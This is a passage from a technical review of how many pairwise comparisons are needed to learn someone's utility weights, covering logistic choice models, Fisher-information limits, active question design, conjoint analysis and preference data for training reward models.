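The lemma is so pessimistic for two reasons. First, its proof bounds the random gradient of the log-likelihood as if every answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, but lopsided answers vary less. Accounting for this reduces the factor from 1/γ² to at most 1/γ in large samples. Second, the proof treats every pair as if it had the largest possible utility difference. If w·Δ is instead spread evenly between −5 and 5, the average slope of the logistic curve is 0.099, only 2.5 times smaller than its maximum. For an even spread between −R and R, the average slope falls in proportion to 1/R. Information about the length of the weight vector falls faster, as 1/R³, but still not exponentially.

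For normally distributed difference vectors, the numbers of comparisons that Hsu and Mazumdar prove for learning the direction of the weights contain no exponential factor. When s is above 1, the number is of order ms²/ε². For smaller s, it is of order ms/ε², as given earlier, because only pairs with margins up to about s have uncertain answers. These pairs make up a share of order s of all pairs, and each provides information of order 1/s², so an average comparison provides information of order 1/s. Errors only make learning harder here, because the sample always contains near-ties whose correct answers would locate the weights.

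When every comparison is lopsided, the number of answers needed does grow exponentially with the utility difference. If all the pairs have a utility difference of 5, each answer carries 38 times less information than an answer about a near-tie. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when developers train a language model by comparing its new replies with those of an older, weaker model. Suppose the old reply has utility 0 and two new ones have utilities 5 and 6. The new replies beat the old one 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time. Each new reply must be compared with the old one about 2,000 times before the difference between these rates is twice its standard error. Comparing the two new replies directly gives equally strong evidence after about 15 answers.

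Earlier researchers had conjectured that the number of comparisons might have to grow exponentially with the range of utilities. Chen and colleagues disproved this with an algorithm for which the number grows only polynomially. The algorithm regularly replaces the model it compares against, so that the replies from that model improve along with the new ones.

Guarantees for data collected in advance still depend on the smallest slope of the logistic function. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies comparisons between whole sequences of actions, whose total reward can range from 0 to the number of steps, H. Its upper bound on the number of comparisons needed includes the smallest slope over that range, which shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer. The bound grows as this slope shrinks, but an upper bound doesn't show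 that the extra comparisons are necessary.

Lower bounds that do grow exponentially arise because the learner rarely sees the best option, not because the logistic curve has flat parts. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) recounts two such results, in which the model that supplies the options produces the best one so rarely that the learner needs exponentially many samples just to see it once.

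### When the sample is small or the answers are very consistent

The large-sample formula can fail when n isn't much larger than m. If some weight vector fits every answer, the likelihood has no maximum, as with a wine that wins all its comparisons. With ten features and twenty comparisons in general position, weight vectors can produce exactly half of the 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, so even answers chosen by coin toss have a one-in-two chance of fitting some weight vector perfectly.

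Consistent answers make a perfect fit more likely. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) points out that a stronger signal (a smaller s) can therefore worsen maximum likelihood estimates of the choice probabilities, even though it makes the answers easier to predict. Zhu and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by limiting the length of the weight vector in advance. If the weights are non-negative, fixing their sum and the error scale has the same effect.

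Even when the estimate exists, it can be biased. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that when m is a fixed share of n, the estimates centre on a multiple of the true weights. This multiple grows with the share and the signal strength. This scaling doesn't affect the ranking of flats, but it makes the renter look more consistent than they are.

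### Other error distributions

The argument behind Lemma 3.1 doesn't depend on the logistic formula in particular. In Theorem 7, Ge and colleagues extend the bound to any error distribution F for which some γ > 0 satisfies

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ for all z,

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing the left side by F(z)² gives the curvature of −log F(z), which is what one recorded answer adds to the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises. The condition therefore ensures that every answer contributes some curvature.

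For the logistic distribution, F′ = F(1 − F) and F″ = F(1 − F)(1 − 2F), so the left side simplifies to

F³(1 − F).

This approaches zero when F approaches 0 or 1, so no positive γ works for all z. In fact, no distribution function meets the condition as written, because log F would have to curve downwards by at least γ everywhere. It would then eventually fall as z increases, but a distribution function never falls.

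The theorem becomes meaningful if the condition only has to hold for margins that can occur. In the setting of Ge and colleagues, these lie between −1 and 1, so F³(1 − F) is at least 0.014 for logistic errors with s = 1. The proof uses the curvature itself, F(1 − F), which is at least 0.197 over the same range.

The proof has another gap that is easy to repair. It treats F′ as always smaller than F because F′ is a density and F a probability. The inequality holds for the logistic distribution with s = 1 but not for the standard Gaussian, where F′(−1) = 0.242 and F(−1) = 0.159. A density has no general upper limit, since it depends on the unit of utility. For margins between −1 and 1, the Gaussian ratio F′/F is at most 1.53, so correcting the error changes only the constant. The curvature is at least 0.37 over the same range, so the theorem also covers Thurstone's model, as intended.

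### How much of the error model must the analyst know?

In the example with two pairs, the analyst used both the logistic formula and the value s = 1, but knowing the error scale s in advance is not essential. If s is unknown, each frequency gives w·Δ/s, and adding a third pair whose difference vector is linearly independent of the first two is enough to find w₁/s, w₂/s and w₃/s. Since the weights must sum to 1, these values also determine s.

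The exact formula also matters little when errors are large compared with the margins, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Between margins of −0.3 and 0.3, the logistic curve with s = 1 stays within 0.001 of the line 1/2 + z/4. Any other smooth error distribution would also give frequencies that rise almost in proportion to w·Δ, and the ratios of those rises give the weights.

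If the analyst knows only that F is the same for every pair and increases with the margin, the choice frequencies still show which of two margins is larger. For example, suppose the renter picks the better flat 56.2 per cent of the time when Δ = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and 54.7 per cent when Δ = (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). The first margin must be larger, and subtracting the second difference vector from the first shows that w₁ > w₃. Without errors in the answers, neither pair would reveal this. The analyst needs about 9,000 answers about each pair before the gap between the frequencies is twice its standard error.

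If the features are normally distributed, the weights can be estimated without knowing F. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, code each answer as +1 or −1, multiply it by the difference vector Δ, average over all comparisons and correct for the covariance of the features. If the entries of Δ are independent standard normal variables, Δ can be split into a part along w and an independent part at right angles to it. The answer depends only on the first part, so its product with the second averages to zero, and the expected value of the estimate points along w. The length of the estimate depends on F, but rescaling the weights by a positive number doesn't change how they rank the options.

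Their guarantee covers pairs drawn at random from N options, so the same option appears in many comparisons. Earlier analyses had assumed that every option appears only once. For a fixed covariance of the features, the method has an error of at most ε with high probability if N is of order m/ε² and the number of comparisons is of order

mN·log³N/ε²,

with an extra logarithmic factor in N in the full theorem. This bound is probably far from tight. For ten features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, N is 1,000 and the formula gives about 330 million comparisons, but 1,000 options form only 499,500 distinct pairs.

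If the features aren't normally distributed, the average can point in the wrong direction however much data there is. Errors can help here too. For a renter with weights (2/3, 1/3) on two independent, uniformly distributed features, the method arrives at (0.679, 0.321) from unlimited error-free answers. It arrives at (0.667, 0.333) from unlimited answers with s = 1, because F is then nearly linear over the range of margins.

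Hsu and Mazumdar use the plain average when s is above 1. When s is smaller, answers are more consistent and the plain average wastes information, so they choose the weights that minimise the average shortfall instead. An answer that agrees with the candidate weights has no shortfall. For any other answer, the shortfall is the utility that the renter gave up according to those weights. This method doesn't use the value of s, and it needs the optimal number of comparisons up to logarithmic factors. However, their proof assumes that the difference vectors are normally distributed and the errors are logistic, and they know of no fast algorithm that is guaranteed to find the minimum.

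The weakest assumption is that the better option wins at least half the time, while the errors may follow a different distribution for each pair. In 1975, the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator for this case. It picks the weights that agree with the most answers. Hsu and Mazumdar use the same rule when s is below about ε.

We can no longer infer the size of a margin from frequencies, so the method depends on near-ties, as learning from error-free answers does. To recover the direction of the weights, Manski requires that the difference vectors don't all lie in one plane through the origin, and that some feature with a non-zero weight has a difference that can take any value on the real line, whatever the differences in the other features. This support condition guarantees that any two weight vectors pointing in different directions rank some pairs differently.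 Features between 0 and 1 don't satisfy it, but it is stricter than necessary. Pairs close to a tie in every direction away from w can also distinguish w from vectors pointing in other directions, but pairs in which one flat is better on every feature can't.

The maximum score estimator also learns more slowly. Suppose the candidate weights are at distance ε from the truth. They disagree with the true weights about a share of pairs of order ε. These pairs have margins of order ε, so their answers favour the true weights only slightly, and the expected score falls by ε² in total. Over n comparisons, the random variation in the difference between the two scores is of order √(ε/n). The fall in the score stands out only if

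ε² > √(ε/n), or ε > n^(−1/3).

Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error falls at this cube-root rate. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, versus four times with maximum likelihood.

| Method | Assumption about the errors | What the pairs must provide | Growth with 1/ε for fixed m and s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Known shape of F | Variation in every direction | 1/ε² |
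| Average of signed differences | The same unknown F for every pair | Normal differences | 1/ε² for independent pairs |
| Maximum score | The better option wins at least half the time | Near-ties in every direction | 1/ε³ |

The weaker assumptions have a practical advantage, since maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong weights if the assumed F is wrong.

### Response times as a second measure of the margin

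An analyst can also learn about margins from how long people take to answer. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, a person accumulates evidence about two options over time. The running total drifts towards the better option at a rate of w·Δ but also fluctuates randomly. The person chooses when it reaches a limit of a in favour of one option or −a in favour of the other. If the fluctuations have variance 1 per unit of time, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1/(2a), and the average decision time is

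(a/(w·Δ))·tanh(a·w·Δ).

Close decisions take longest on average. In this model, the choice and the decision time together give as much information about w·Δ as the whole accumulation process, and their Fisher information equals the average decision time. We can compare this with the information in the choice alone, for s = 1.

| Margin | Information from the choice | Information from the choice and its duration | Ratio |
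|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.099 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.050 | 1,100 |

Response times therefore add almost no information for the pair with a margin of 0.19, which would still need about 1,600 repetitions. They help most when the margin is large, because the choice is then nearly certain but the response time still indicates the margin's size. As the margin grows, the information from the choice alone falls exponentially, while the information from the choice and response time together falls only as one over the margin.

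These figures assume that the analyst knows the limit a and that the measured times cover only deciding. In practice, the times also include reading and distractions, and people may be more careful with some pairs than with others.

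## What is gained by choosing the comparisons?

A letting site may never show the pairs that would reveal a renter's weights. An analyst who constructs the pairs can ask about any trade-off, including ones that never arise on the site. Ge and colleagues conclude that this approach, active learning, can always recover the weights, even when answers contain errors. They also claim that it needs fewer comparisons than passive learning when there are errors. The first conclusion holds if the analyst can construct any pair, but the second doesn't follow from their proof.

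### Halving the possible weights

Their Algorithm 1 handles error-free answers by repeatedly halving a range. The weight vectors that are non-negative and sum to 1 form a shape with m − 1 dimensions, which is the triangle when m = 3. The algorithm draws m − 1 perpendicular axes through this shape and searches along them one at a time. On each axis, it takes the range of positions that the answers so far allow, finds the plane that halves this range, and constructs a pair whose difference vector Δ is perpendicular to that plane, so that the answer shows which half contains w.

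For the renter with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose the first axis measures w₁ − w₂, the amount by which floor space matters more than quiet. This can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. To ask whether it exceeds 1/4, the analyst uses the fact that the weights sum to 1 and rewrites the condition as

w₁ − w₂ > ¼(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), or 0.75w₁ − 1.25w₂ − 0.25w₃ > 0.

Dividing by 1.25 gives Δ = (0.6, −1, −0.2). The analyst can therefore offer one flat that scores 0.6 for floor space and 0 for everything else, and another that scores 1 for quiet, 0.2 for closeness to work and 0 for floor space.

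| Question | Δ | w·Δ for this renter | Range left for w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is w₁ − w₂ above 0? | (1, −1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2? | (0.33, −1, −0.33) | −0.20 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Above 1/4? | (0.6, −1, −0.2) | −0.04 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Above 1/8? | (0.78, −1, −0.11) | 0.07 | 0.125 to 0.25 |

The algorithm moves to the next axis once the range is no longer than 2ε/√(m − 1). When it has finished, w lies in a cube with sides of that length. The centre of the cube is at most half a diagonal away from w, and half a diagonal is

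(√(m − 1)/2) × (2ε/√(m − 1)) = ε.

With ten features and ε = 0.01, the algorithm searches nine axes and stops on each when the range is at most 0.0067. Each range starts at √2 or less, so eight halvings per axis are enough, or 72 questions in total. By Theorem 9, the number of questions is of order m·log(√m/ε). In its proof, the constructed pair may miss the intended plane slightly, so an answer may remove only two fifths of the range instead of half. This raises the total to between 90 and 100.

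No method can do much better than 72 comparisons. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n answers, and each leads to one estimate. These estimates can come within 0.01 of every possible weight vector only if n is at least 42.

In active learning, halving the tolerated error adds one question per axis, or nine for ten features. In passive learning with error-free answers, halving the error doubles the number of comparisons, even if the difference vectors point in all directions equally often. Active learning also avoids the pairs in Theorem 8, in which one flat is better on every feature. It chooses pairs whose planes cut the set of possible weights, and these pairs always involve a trade-off.

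### What the construction requires

The analyst needs to find an option with a prescribed list of features, which means inverting the feature map φ. This is trivial if the features are the raw measurements, and linear programming can do it if φ is a linear function plus a constant. For other maps, Ge and colleagues suggest numerical methods such as Newton's method. They count the questions but not the computing time needed to construct them.

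An inverse may not exist. For example, if φ contains both the floor area and its logarithm, two flats can't differ in only one of them. With only three yes-or-no features, such as a balcony, a lift and a garden, choosing the pairs can't make the 12 pieces of the triangle any smaller.

As written, the algorithm also fixes one option at x = 0 and sets the other to Δ, so some of the second option's features could be negative. We can avoid this by giving the positive entries of Δ to one flat and the absolute values of the negative entries to the other, as in the example.

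An analyst who can only choose from existing pairs has a weaker guarantee. With the items on a parabola described earlier, the analyst needed at least N − 1 questions for some people, even with the best choice of questions.

### Repeating each question

A single wrong answer makes Algorithm 1 permanently discard the half that contains the true weights. A renter is also most likely to answer the last questions wrong. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the final cut on each axis passes within 0.0067 of w. If Δ has length 1 and the error scale is s = 0.1, the renter picks the better flat at most 51.7 per cent of the time.

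Algorithm 2 asks each constructed question T times. If one answer has a clear majority, the algorithm trusts it and halves the range. If the answers are nearly even, the plane probably passes very close to w, so the algorithm records that plane and moves to the next axis. The number of repetitions depends on

p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)),

the chance of a correct answer when w is at the largest distance from the plane that the target accuracy allows. Theorem 10 states that an order of log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)² comparisons are enough. This is roughly the number for a single cut. The last step of the proof drops the number of cuts, which is of order m·log(√m/ε).

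Corollary 11 applies the theorem to the Bradley–Terry model, and its proof contains the claim that active learning is faster. However, it replaces 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² with exp(−ε/√(m − 1)), which never exceeds 1. With this factor, the number of comparisons would hardly depend on the accuracy required. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the expression gives between four and five comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate.

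The correct value follows from the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4 when s = 1. For small ε,

p₀ − 1/2 ≈ ε/(4√(m − 1)), so 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² ≈ 16(m − 1)/ε².

With ten features and ε = 0.1, each cut needs about 14,400 repetitions, ignoring constants and the factor for δ. There are up to 45 cuts, so the total can reach about 650,000 comparisons. By the large-sample formula, comparing random flats with uniform features takes about 24,000. The number for chosen comparisons is still polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and m, as in the corollary.

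Ge and colleagues also use two different units for ε when they compare active with passive learning. In their passive bound, which is of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε, ε is a squared distance, whereas in the proofs for active learning it is a distance. If ε is a distance in both, the passive bound is of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε², provided the pairs vary enough in every direction. The bound for Algorithm 2 is of order m²/ε², up to logarithms. By these bounds, active learning is slower, although an upper bound for one algorithm doesn't show what a better choice of questions could achieve.

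### A limit on every choice of questions

The Fisher information does show this. In the Bradley–Terry model with error scale s, each answer contributes p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ/s² to it. The diagonal entries of this contribution sum to p(1 − p)|Δ|²/s². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and no entry of Δ exceeds 1 in absolute value, the sum is at most m/(4s²) for any pair.

After n answers, the eigenvalues of the total information therefore sum to at most nm/(4s²). The expected squared error of an unbiased estimate is at least the sum of their inverses, which is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. Hence

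expected squared error ≥ 4ms²/n, or n ≥ 4ms²/ε².

With s = 1, ten features and ε = 0.1, this comes to 4,000 comparisons. The limit also applies when each question depends on earlier answers, because it caps what any single answer can add.

Random flats with uniform features need about 24m/ε² comparisons, so for s = 1 the best possible choice of questions saves a factor of 6. An analyst can get nearly all of this saving without looking at any answers, by tossing a coin for each feature to decide which flat gets the best possible value and which gets the worst. Every entry of Δ is then 1 or −1, so the average squared difference in a feature is 1, compared with 1/6 for random flats. Using small differences also explains part of the excess in the bound for Algorithm 2, which uses difference vectors of length 1 although they could be up to √m long.

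Adapting the questions helps more when the renter is consistent. The next table assumes ten equally important features and ε = 0.01. It also uses the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which lowers the limit from 4ms²/ε² to 4(m − 1)²s²/(mε²).

| Error scale s | Wrong answers about random flats | Comparisons of random flats needed | Fewest possible for any choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 2.2 million | 324,000 |
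| 0.1 | 29% | 29,000 | 3,240 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1,800 | 42 |

The last entry is the limit for error-free answers, which is higher here than the limit from the Fisher information. When s is small, most random pairs have such unequal utilities that the answer is predictable. An analyst who already has a rough idea of the weights can make up pairs of flats that differ greatly but have nearly equal utilities, so every question falls in the informative range.

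For any fixed s, however, the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² whether or not the analyst chooses the pairs. The logarithmic growth of Algorithm 1 depends on error-free answers. When answers contain errors, choosing the pairs reduces the number of comparisons by a constant factor and protects against a bad distribution of pairs. For example, if all the site's flats are on one street, adding a few constructed flats elsewhere can begin to reveal what closeness to work is worth.

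### Choosing questions in market research

Market researchers adapted questions to earlier answers long before this theory. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a respondent repeatedly picks a favourite from a few product descriptions, and the researcher estimates how much each feature contributes to utility. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) designed each question from the same respondent's previous choices.

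Like Algorithm 1, their method keeps track of the region of weights that fit the answers so far and cuts it through the middle. Algorithm 1 follows axes fixed in advance, whereas the polyhedral method cuts across the longest axis of the current region. A cut along that axis would leave two long, thin pieces and add precision where the estimate is already precise. Computing the longest axis exactly takes too long with many features, so the program fits an ellipsoid around the region's "analytic centre", the point with the largest geometric mean distance to the boundaries.

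The two ends of the longest axis are weight vectors that fit all the answers but differ greatly. For each, the program designs the product that a person with those weights would like best within a budget. It sets the "prices" of the features equal to the weights at the centre, so a person with the central weights would be nearly indifferent between the two products. People with other weights in the region usually have a clear preference, and both answers are about equally likely. A question with four products uses the two longest axes.

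Toubia and colleagues compared four ways of designing questions in simulations. Each condition had 1,000 respondents, who each answered 16 questions offering four products. One design was random, one was a standard fixed questionnaire, and one was a fixed questionnaire tuned to pretest data. The ratio of typical utilities to errors was six times as high in the conditions with accurate answers as in the others. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated weights, relative to their average size.

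| Answers and tastes | Random | Fixed | Tuned by pretest | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Error-prone answers, varied tastes | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Error-prone answers, similar tastes | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

With accurate answers, the polyhedral questions reduced the error by 4 to 6 per cent compared with random ones. With error-prone answers, they did slightly worse than random questions because early mistakes misdirected the later questions. These results use hierarchical Bayes, which improves each person's estimate with data from everyone else. When Toubia and colleagues estimated each respondent's weights from that person's answers alone, the polyhedral questions reduced the error by a third compared with random ones in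 both conditions with accurate answers. Well-chosen questions therefore help more when the estimates can't draw on other respondents' answers.

They also used the method in a real survey about executive education, in which 354 people each answered 12 questions about programmes with eight features. On average, the size of these people's utilities relative to their errors fell between the two levels in the simulations. The answers were about as evenly balanced as the method intended. But the survey used only polyhedral questions, so it can't show whether these did better than random questions would have. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* later addressed the sensitivity to mistakes by taking response errors into account when choosing questions.

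### Volume removal and information gain

Roboticists have a similar problem when they want a machine to move the way a person prefers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied it for autonomous driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their method assigns every possible weight vector a degree of belief. After each answer, it multiplies each belief by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. This reduces the total belief, and the method constructs the question expected to reduce it most. In their driving simulations, this "volume removal" converged faster than methods that didn't choose questions actively or didn't construct new ones. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of rounds and ran a study with real people.

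*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) identifies a flaw in this criterion. If the two options are identical, everyone picks each with probability 1/2, so any answer halves every belief. The criterion rates this question as highly as any other, since no question is guaranteed to remove more than half of the total belief. But the answer reveals nothing, because the beliefs keep the same proportions.

The proposed replacement is information gain, measured in bits:

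information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is the entropy, equal to 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the analyst can't predict the answer. The second is large when even someone who knew the weights couldn't predict it. A good question is one that the analyst is unsure about but the person is not.

For example, suppose the analyst thinks two weight vectors are equally likely. For a pair of identical flats, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If a renter with the first weights would pick flat A 90 per cent of the time and one with the second 10 per cent of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Volume removal scores the two questions equally.

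The same problem affects questions whose options are not identical. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows almost indistinguishable pairs of robot movements chosen by volume removal. In experiments for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, particularly early on, and to faster learning.

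*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) analyses information gain for the ideal-point model. Computing the gain for every pair is slow, so the paper approximates it by choosing questions whose two answers are equally likely and whose plane cuts across the direction of greatest remaining uncertainty. Its method is similar to the polyhedral rule but allows for errors.

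They prove that, for an ideal point drawn uniformly from a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, the mean squared error after n questions is at least

d·2^(−2n/d)/(2πe),

whatever the questions. In ten dimensions, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 therefore takes at least 63 questions. Their upper bound contains a term of this logarithmic kind and a second term for errors in the answers, which grows as 1/ε² (apart from a logarithm) if ε is a distance. They suspected that their lower bound is too optimistic because it ignores errors. The Fisher information limit supports that suspicion, since it contains just such a penalty when differences between options are bounded.

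Their simulations also tested the idea behind Algorithm 2. They placed 10,000 foods in a four-dimensional space and simulated people who answered up to 80 questions. Jamieson and Nowak's ranking procedure with majority voting located the ideal point less accurately than random questions with Bayesian estimation. Majority voting wastes information because it treats a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split alike, while Bayesian estimation uses the difference. The methods based on information gain did better than both of these approaches, even when the errors followed a different distribution from the one they assumed.

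### Optimal design and reward models

In the statistical theory of experimental design, another way to choose questions is to summarise the Fisher information matrix as a single number and pick the set of pairs that optimises it. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated weights, which is the expected squared estimation error. An E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, and so concentrates on the least-tested direction. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.

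D-optimal designs also limit the error in predicted utility differences. Let M be the average of ΔΔᵀ under the design. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, by which ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ is at most m for every available difference vector. If all answers are close to coin tosses and s = 1, the estimated utility difference of any available pair has a variance of at most about 4m/n. With ten features and 4,000 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.1, even for pairs that nobody compared.

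The information depends on p(1 − p), and therefore on the weights the analyst is trying to find. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes that the usual remedy is to plug in a current estimate. It instead proposes designing the questions with a matrix that doesn't involve the weights. This design is safer at the start, when any estimate is poor, but it can't direct questions towards near-ties.

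For language models, developers can apply the same theory to the last layer of a reward model. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats the reward as linear in the layer's input features and scores possible comparisons by the determinant of their Fisher information. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also uses Fisher information to select comparisons, then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood with a penalty on their size.

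These methods usually select from replies that models have already written, so the gain from choosing depends on the candidates available. Constructing a new reply would require finding a text with prescribed features, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is a challenge for language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares seven rules, including random selection, for choosing two replies from those written by a pool of models, and tests the resulting data by training both reward models and language models on it.

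Random selection is a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies a procedure that trains a language model directly on comparisons between its own replies. The paper selects pairs by the model's uncertainty, then filters them by the difference in estimated reward. With the same number of comparisons, this has only a small advantage over random selection. One possible reason is that a strong model's replies are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is usually useful.

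The choice of test also matters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models on batches of 50 comparisons and repeats the experiment with 50 random splits of the data. For each of 1,000 new prompts, every trained model picks the best of eight replies, and two other reward models judge the picks. This test measures agreement with the judges, so it can miss errors the trained models and the judges share.

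### Unreal options and hard questions

The pairs that are most informative in theory can be strange. A flat with the best possible value on five features and the worst possible on five others may not exist, and a renter may have no settled view of it. Ge and colleagues end their slides by asking how to ensure that made-up questions are meaningful. In their paper, they reply that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for classifying text. This shows that useful examples can be constructed in one field, but not that people answer made-up questions as they would answer realistic ones.

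If we keep the options realistic by letting no feature differ by more than half its range, the largest possible |Δ|² falls to a quarter of its value, and the minimum number of comparisons rises from 4m/ε² to 16m/ε² for s = 1. Doubling the error scale s also multiplies the number by four, so an analyst who expects unrealistic options to double s needs no more comparisons with realistic ones.

A separate problem is that people's answers may be noisier on hard questions. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same error scale for every pair, so a near-tie between very different options is the most informative question under the model. Evidence on moral judgements suggests that this assumption can fail. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive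 a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. For some of these six, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's own majority answer, and answers varied more when people found the comparison difficult. Many participants' estimated weights also changed considerably from one session to the next.

Keswani and colleagues simulated how such problems affect active learning. In each setting they generated 50 artificial people, with 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons, and checked the learned weights on 1,000 new comparisons. They tested random questions against two active methods, one that asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate and one that maximises information gain.

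As long as preferences were linear and stable, both active methods were more accurate than random questions. They did not always keep this advantage when preferences changed partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, information gain recovered quickly. When people began to consider only their most important feature, for example, it overtook random questions within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine an estimate of preferences that the person no longer held.

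The second complication was that the model could be wrong. When the simulated people used if–then rules or considered features that the analyst hadn't recorded, the advantage of active learning shrank or disappeared. It remained when the utility was close to linear, for example with only a few interactions among many features.

When Keswani and colleagues added a random error to the utility difference, choosing questions by information gain still beat asking random questions, even with large errors. Asking about the pair closest to a tie helped only when errors were small. When the weights varied randomly from question to question, neither active method had much advantage. The standard deviation of w·Δ is then proportional to the length of Δ, so a pair with larger contrasts also has a larger random error, which removes the main benefit of constructing extreme options.

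An analyst who expects preferences to stabilize can discard the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. Either approach requires knowing about the instability in advance and asking more questions, which offsets some of the reduction that active learning was meant to provide. The simulated people had much simpler preferences than real people do. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random questions.

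## What if utility is not linear in known features?

Suppose a renter judges each flat by its worse feature, so that a flat scoring 0.9 for floor space and 0.3 for quiet is worth 0.3. An analyst who fits a linear utility to this renter's choices will find equal weights, because the renter treats the two features alike. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed, those weights misorder one pair in six, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this error. The analyst can avoid it by assuming less about the utility function, but then usually needs more comparisons.

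### Utility that only changes gradually

One of the weakest useful assumptions is that similar options have similar utilities. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the utilities of two flats never differ by more than the largest difference in any one feature. A function with such a limit on its steepness is called Lipschitz. The renter above has a Lipschitz utility, and so does every renter whose utility is linear with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

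If the answers contain no errors and the analyst can choose the questions, a grid is enough. The analyst cuts the space of flats into cells with sides of length ε, sorts the flats at the centres of the cells, and ranks every other flat by its cell. Each flat's utility is within ε/2 of the utility at the centre, so misordering a pair costs the renter at most ε. With d features there are (1/ε)^d cells, and sorting their centres one at a time takes at most this many questions:

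| Largest tolerated loss ε | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94 | 218 million |
| 0.1 | 573 | 323 billion |
| 0.05 | 3,089 | 433 trillion |

By comparison, 72 chosen questions were enough to find ten linear weights to within 0.01.

Better questions can't avoid this growth. Suppose the utility is constant except for a peak or dip of 0.05 at the centre of each cell of side 0.1. If no question has involved a flat from either of two cells, the analyst can't tell which centre is better, and choosing wrongly may lose 0.1 in utility. To guarantee a smaller loss, the analyst must ask about flats in every cell but one. Each question involves at most two cells, so this takes at least 50 questions with two features and 5 billion with ten. Knowing that more of every feature is better doesn't lower the exponent, because the same argument works with smaller peaks and dips added to a utility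 that rises steadily. Errors in the answers raise the exponent by 2, because telling apart utilities that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers.

Additivity would make the problem much smaller. If the utility is a sum of ten unknown curves, one per feature, the analyst can approximate each curve with ten straight segments. That gives 100 known features with unknown weights instead of 10 billion cells, and the linear bounds apply again, apart from a small approximation error.

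### When do the estimates converge at all?

In economics, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives conditions under which the estimate approaches the person's true preference as the number of comparisons grows. These conditions don't assume any formula for utility.

They assume that preferences are continuous, so small enough changes to two options don't reverse a strict preference between them. They also assume that preferences are "locally strict", meaning that if x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y where the first is strictly better than the second. This rules out regions of indifference. Without it, the analyst could explain any set of forced choices by supposing that the person is indifferent between all options.

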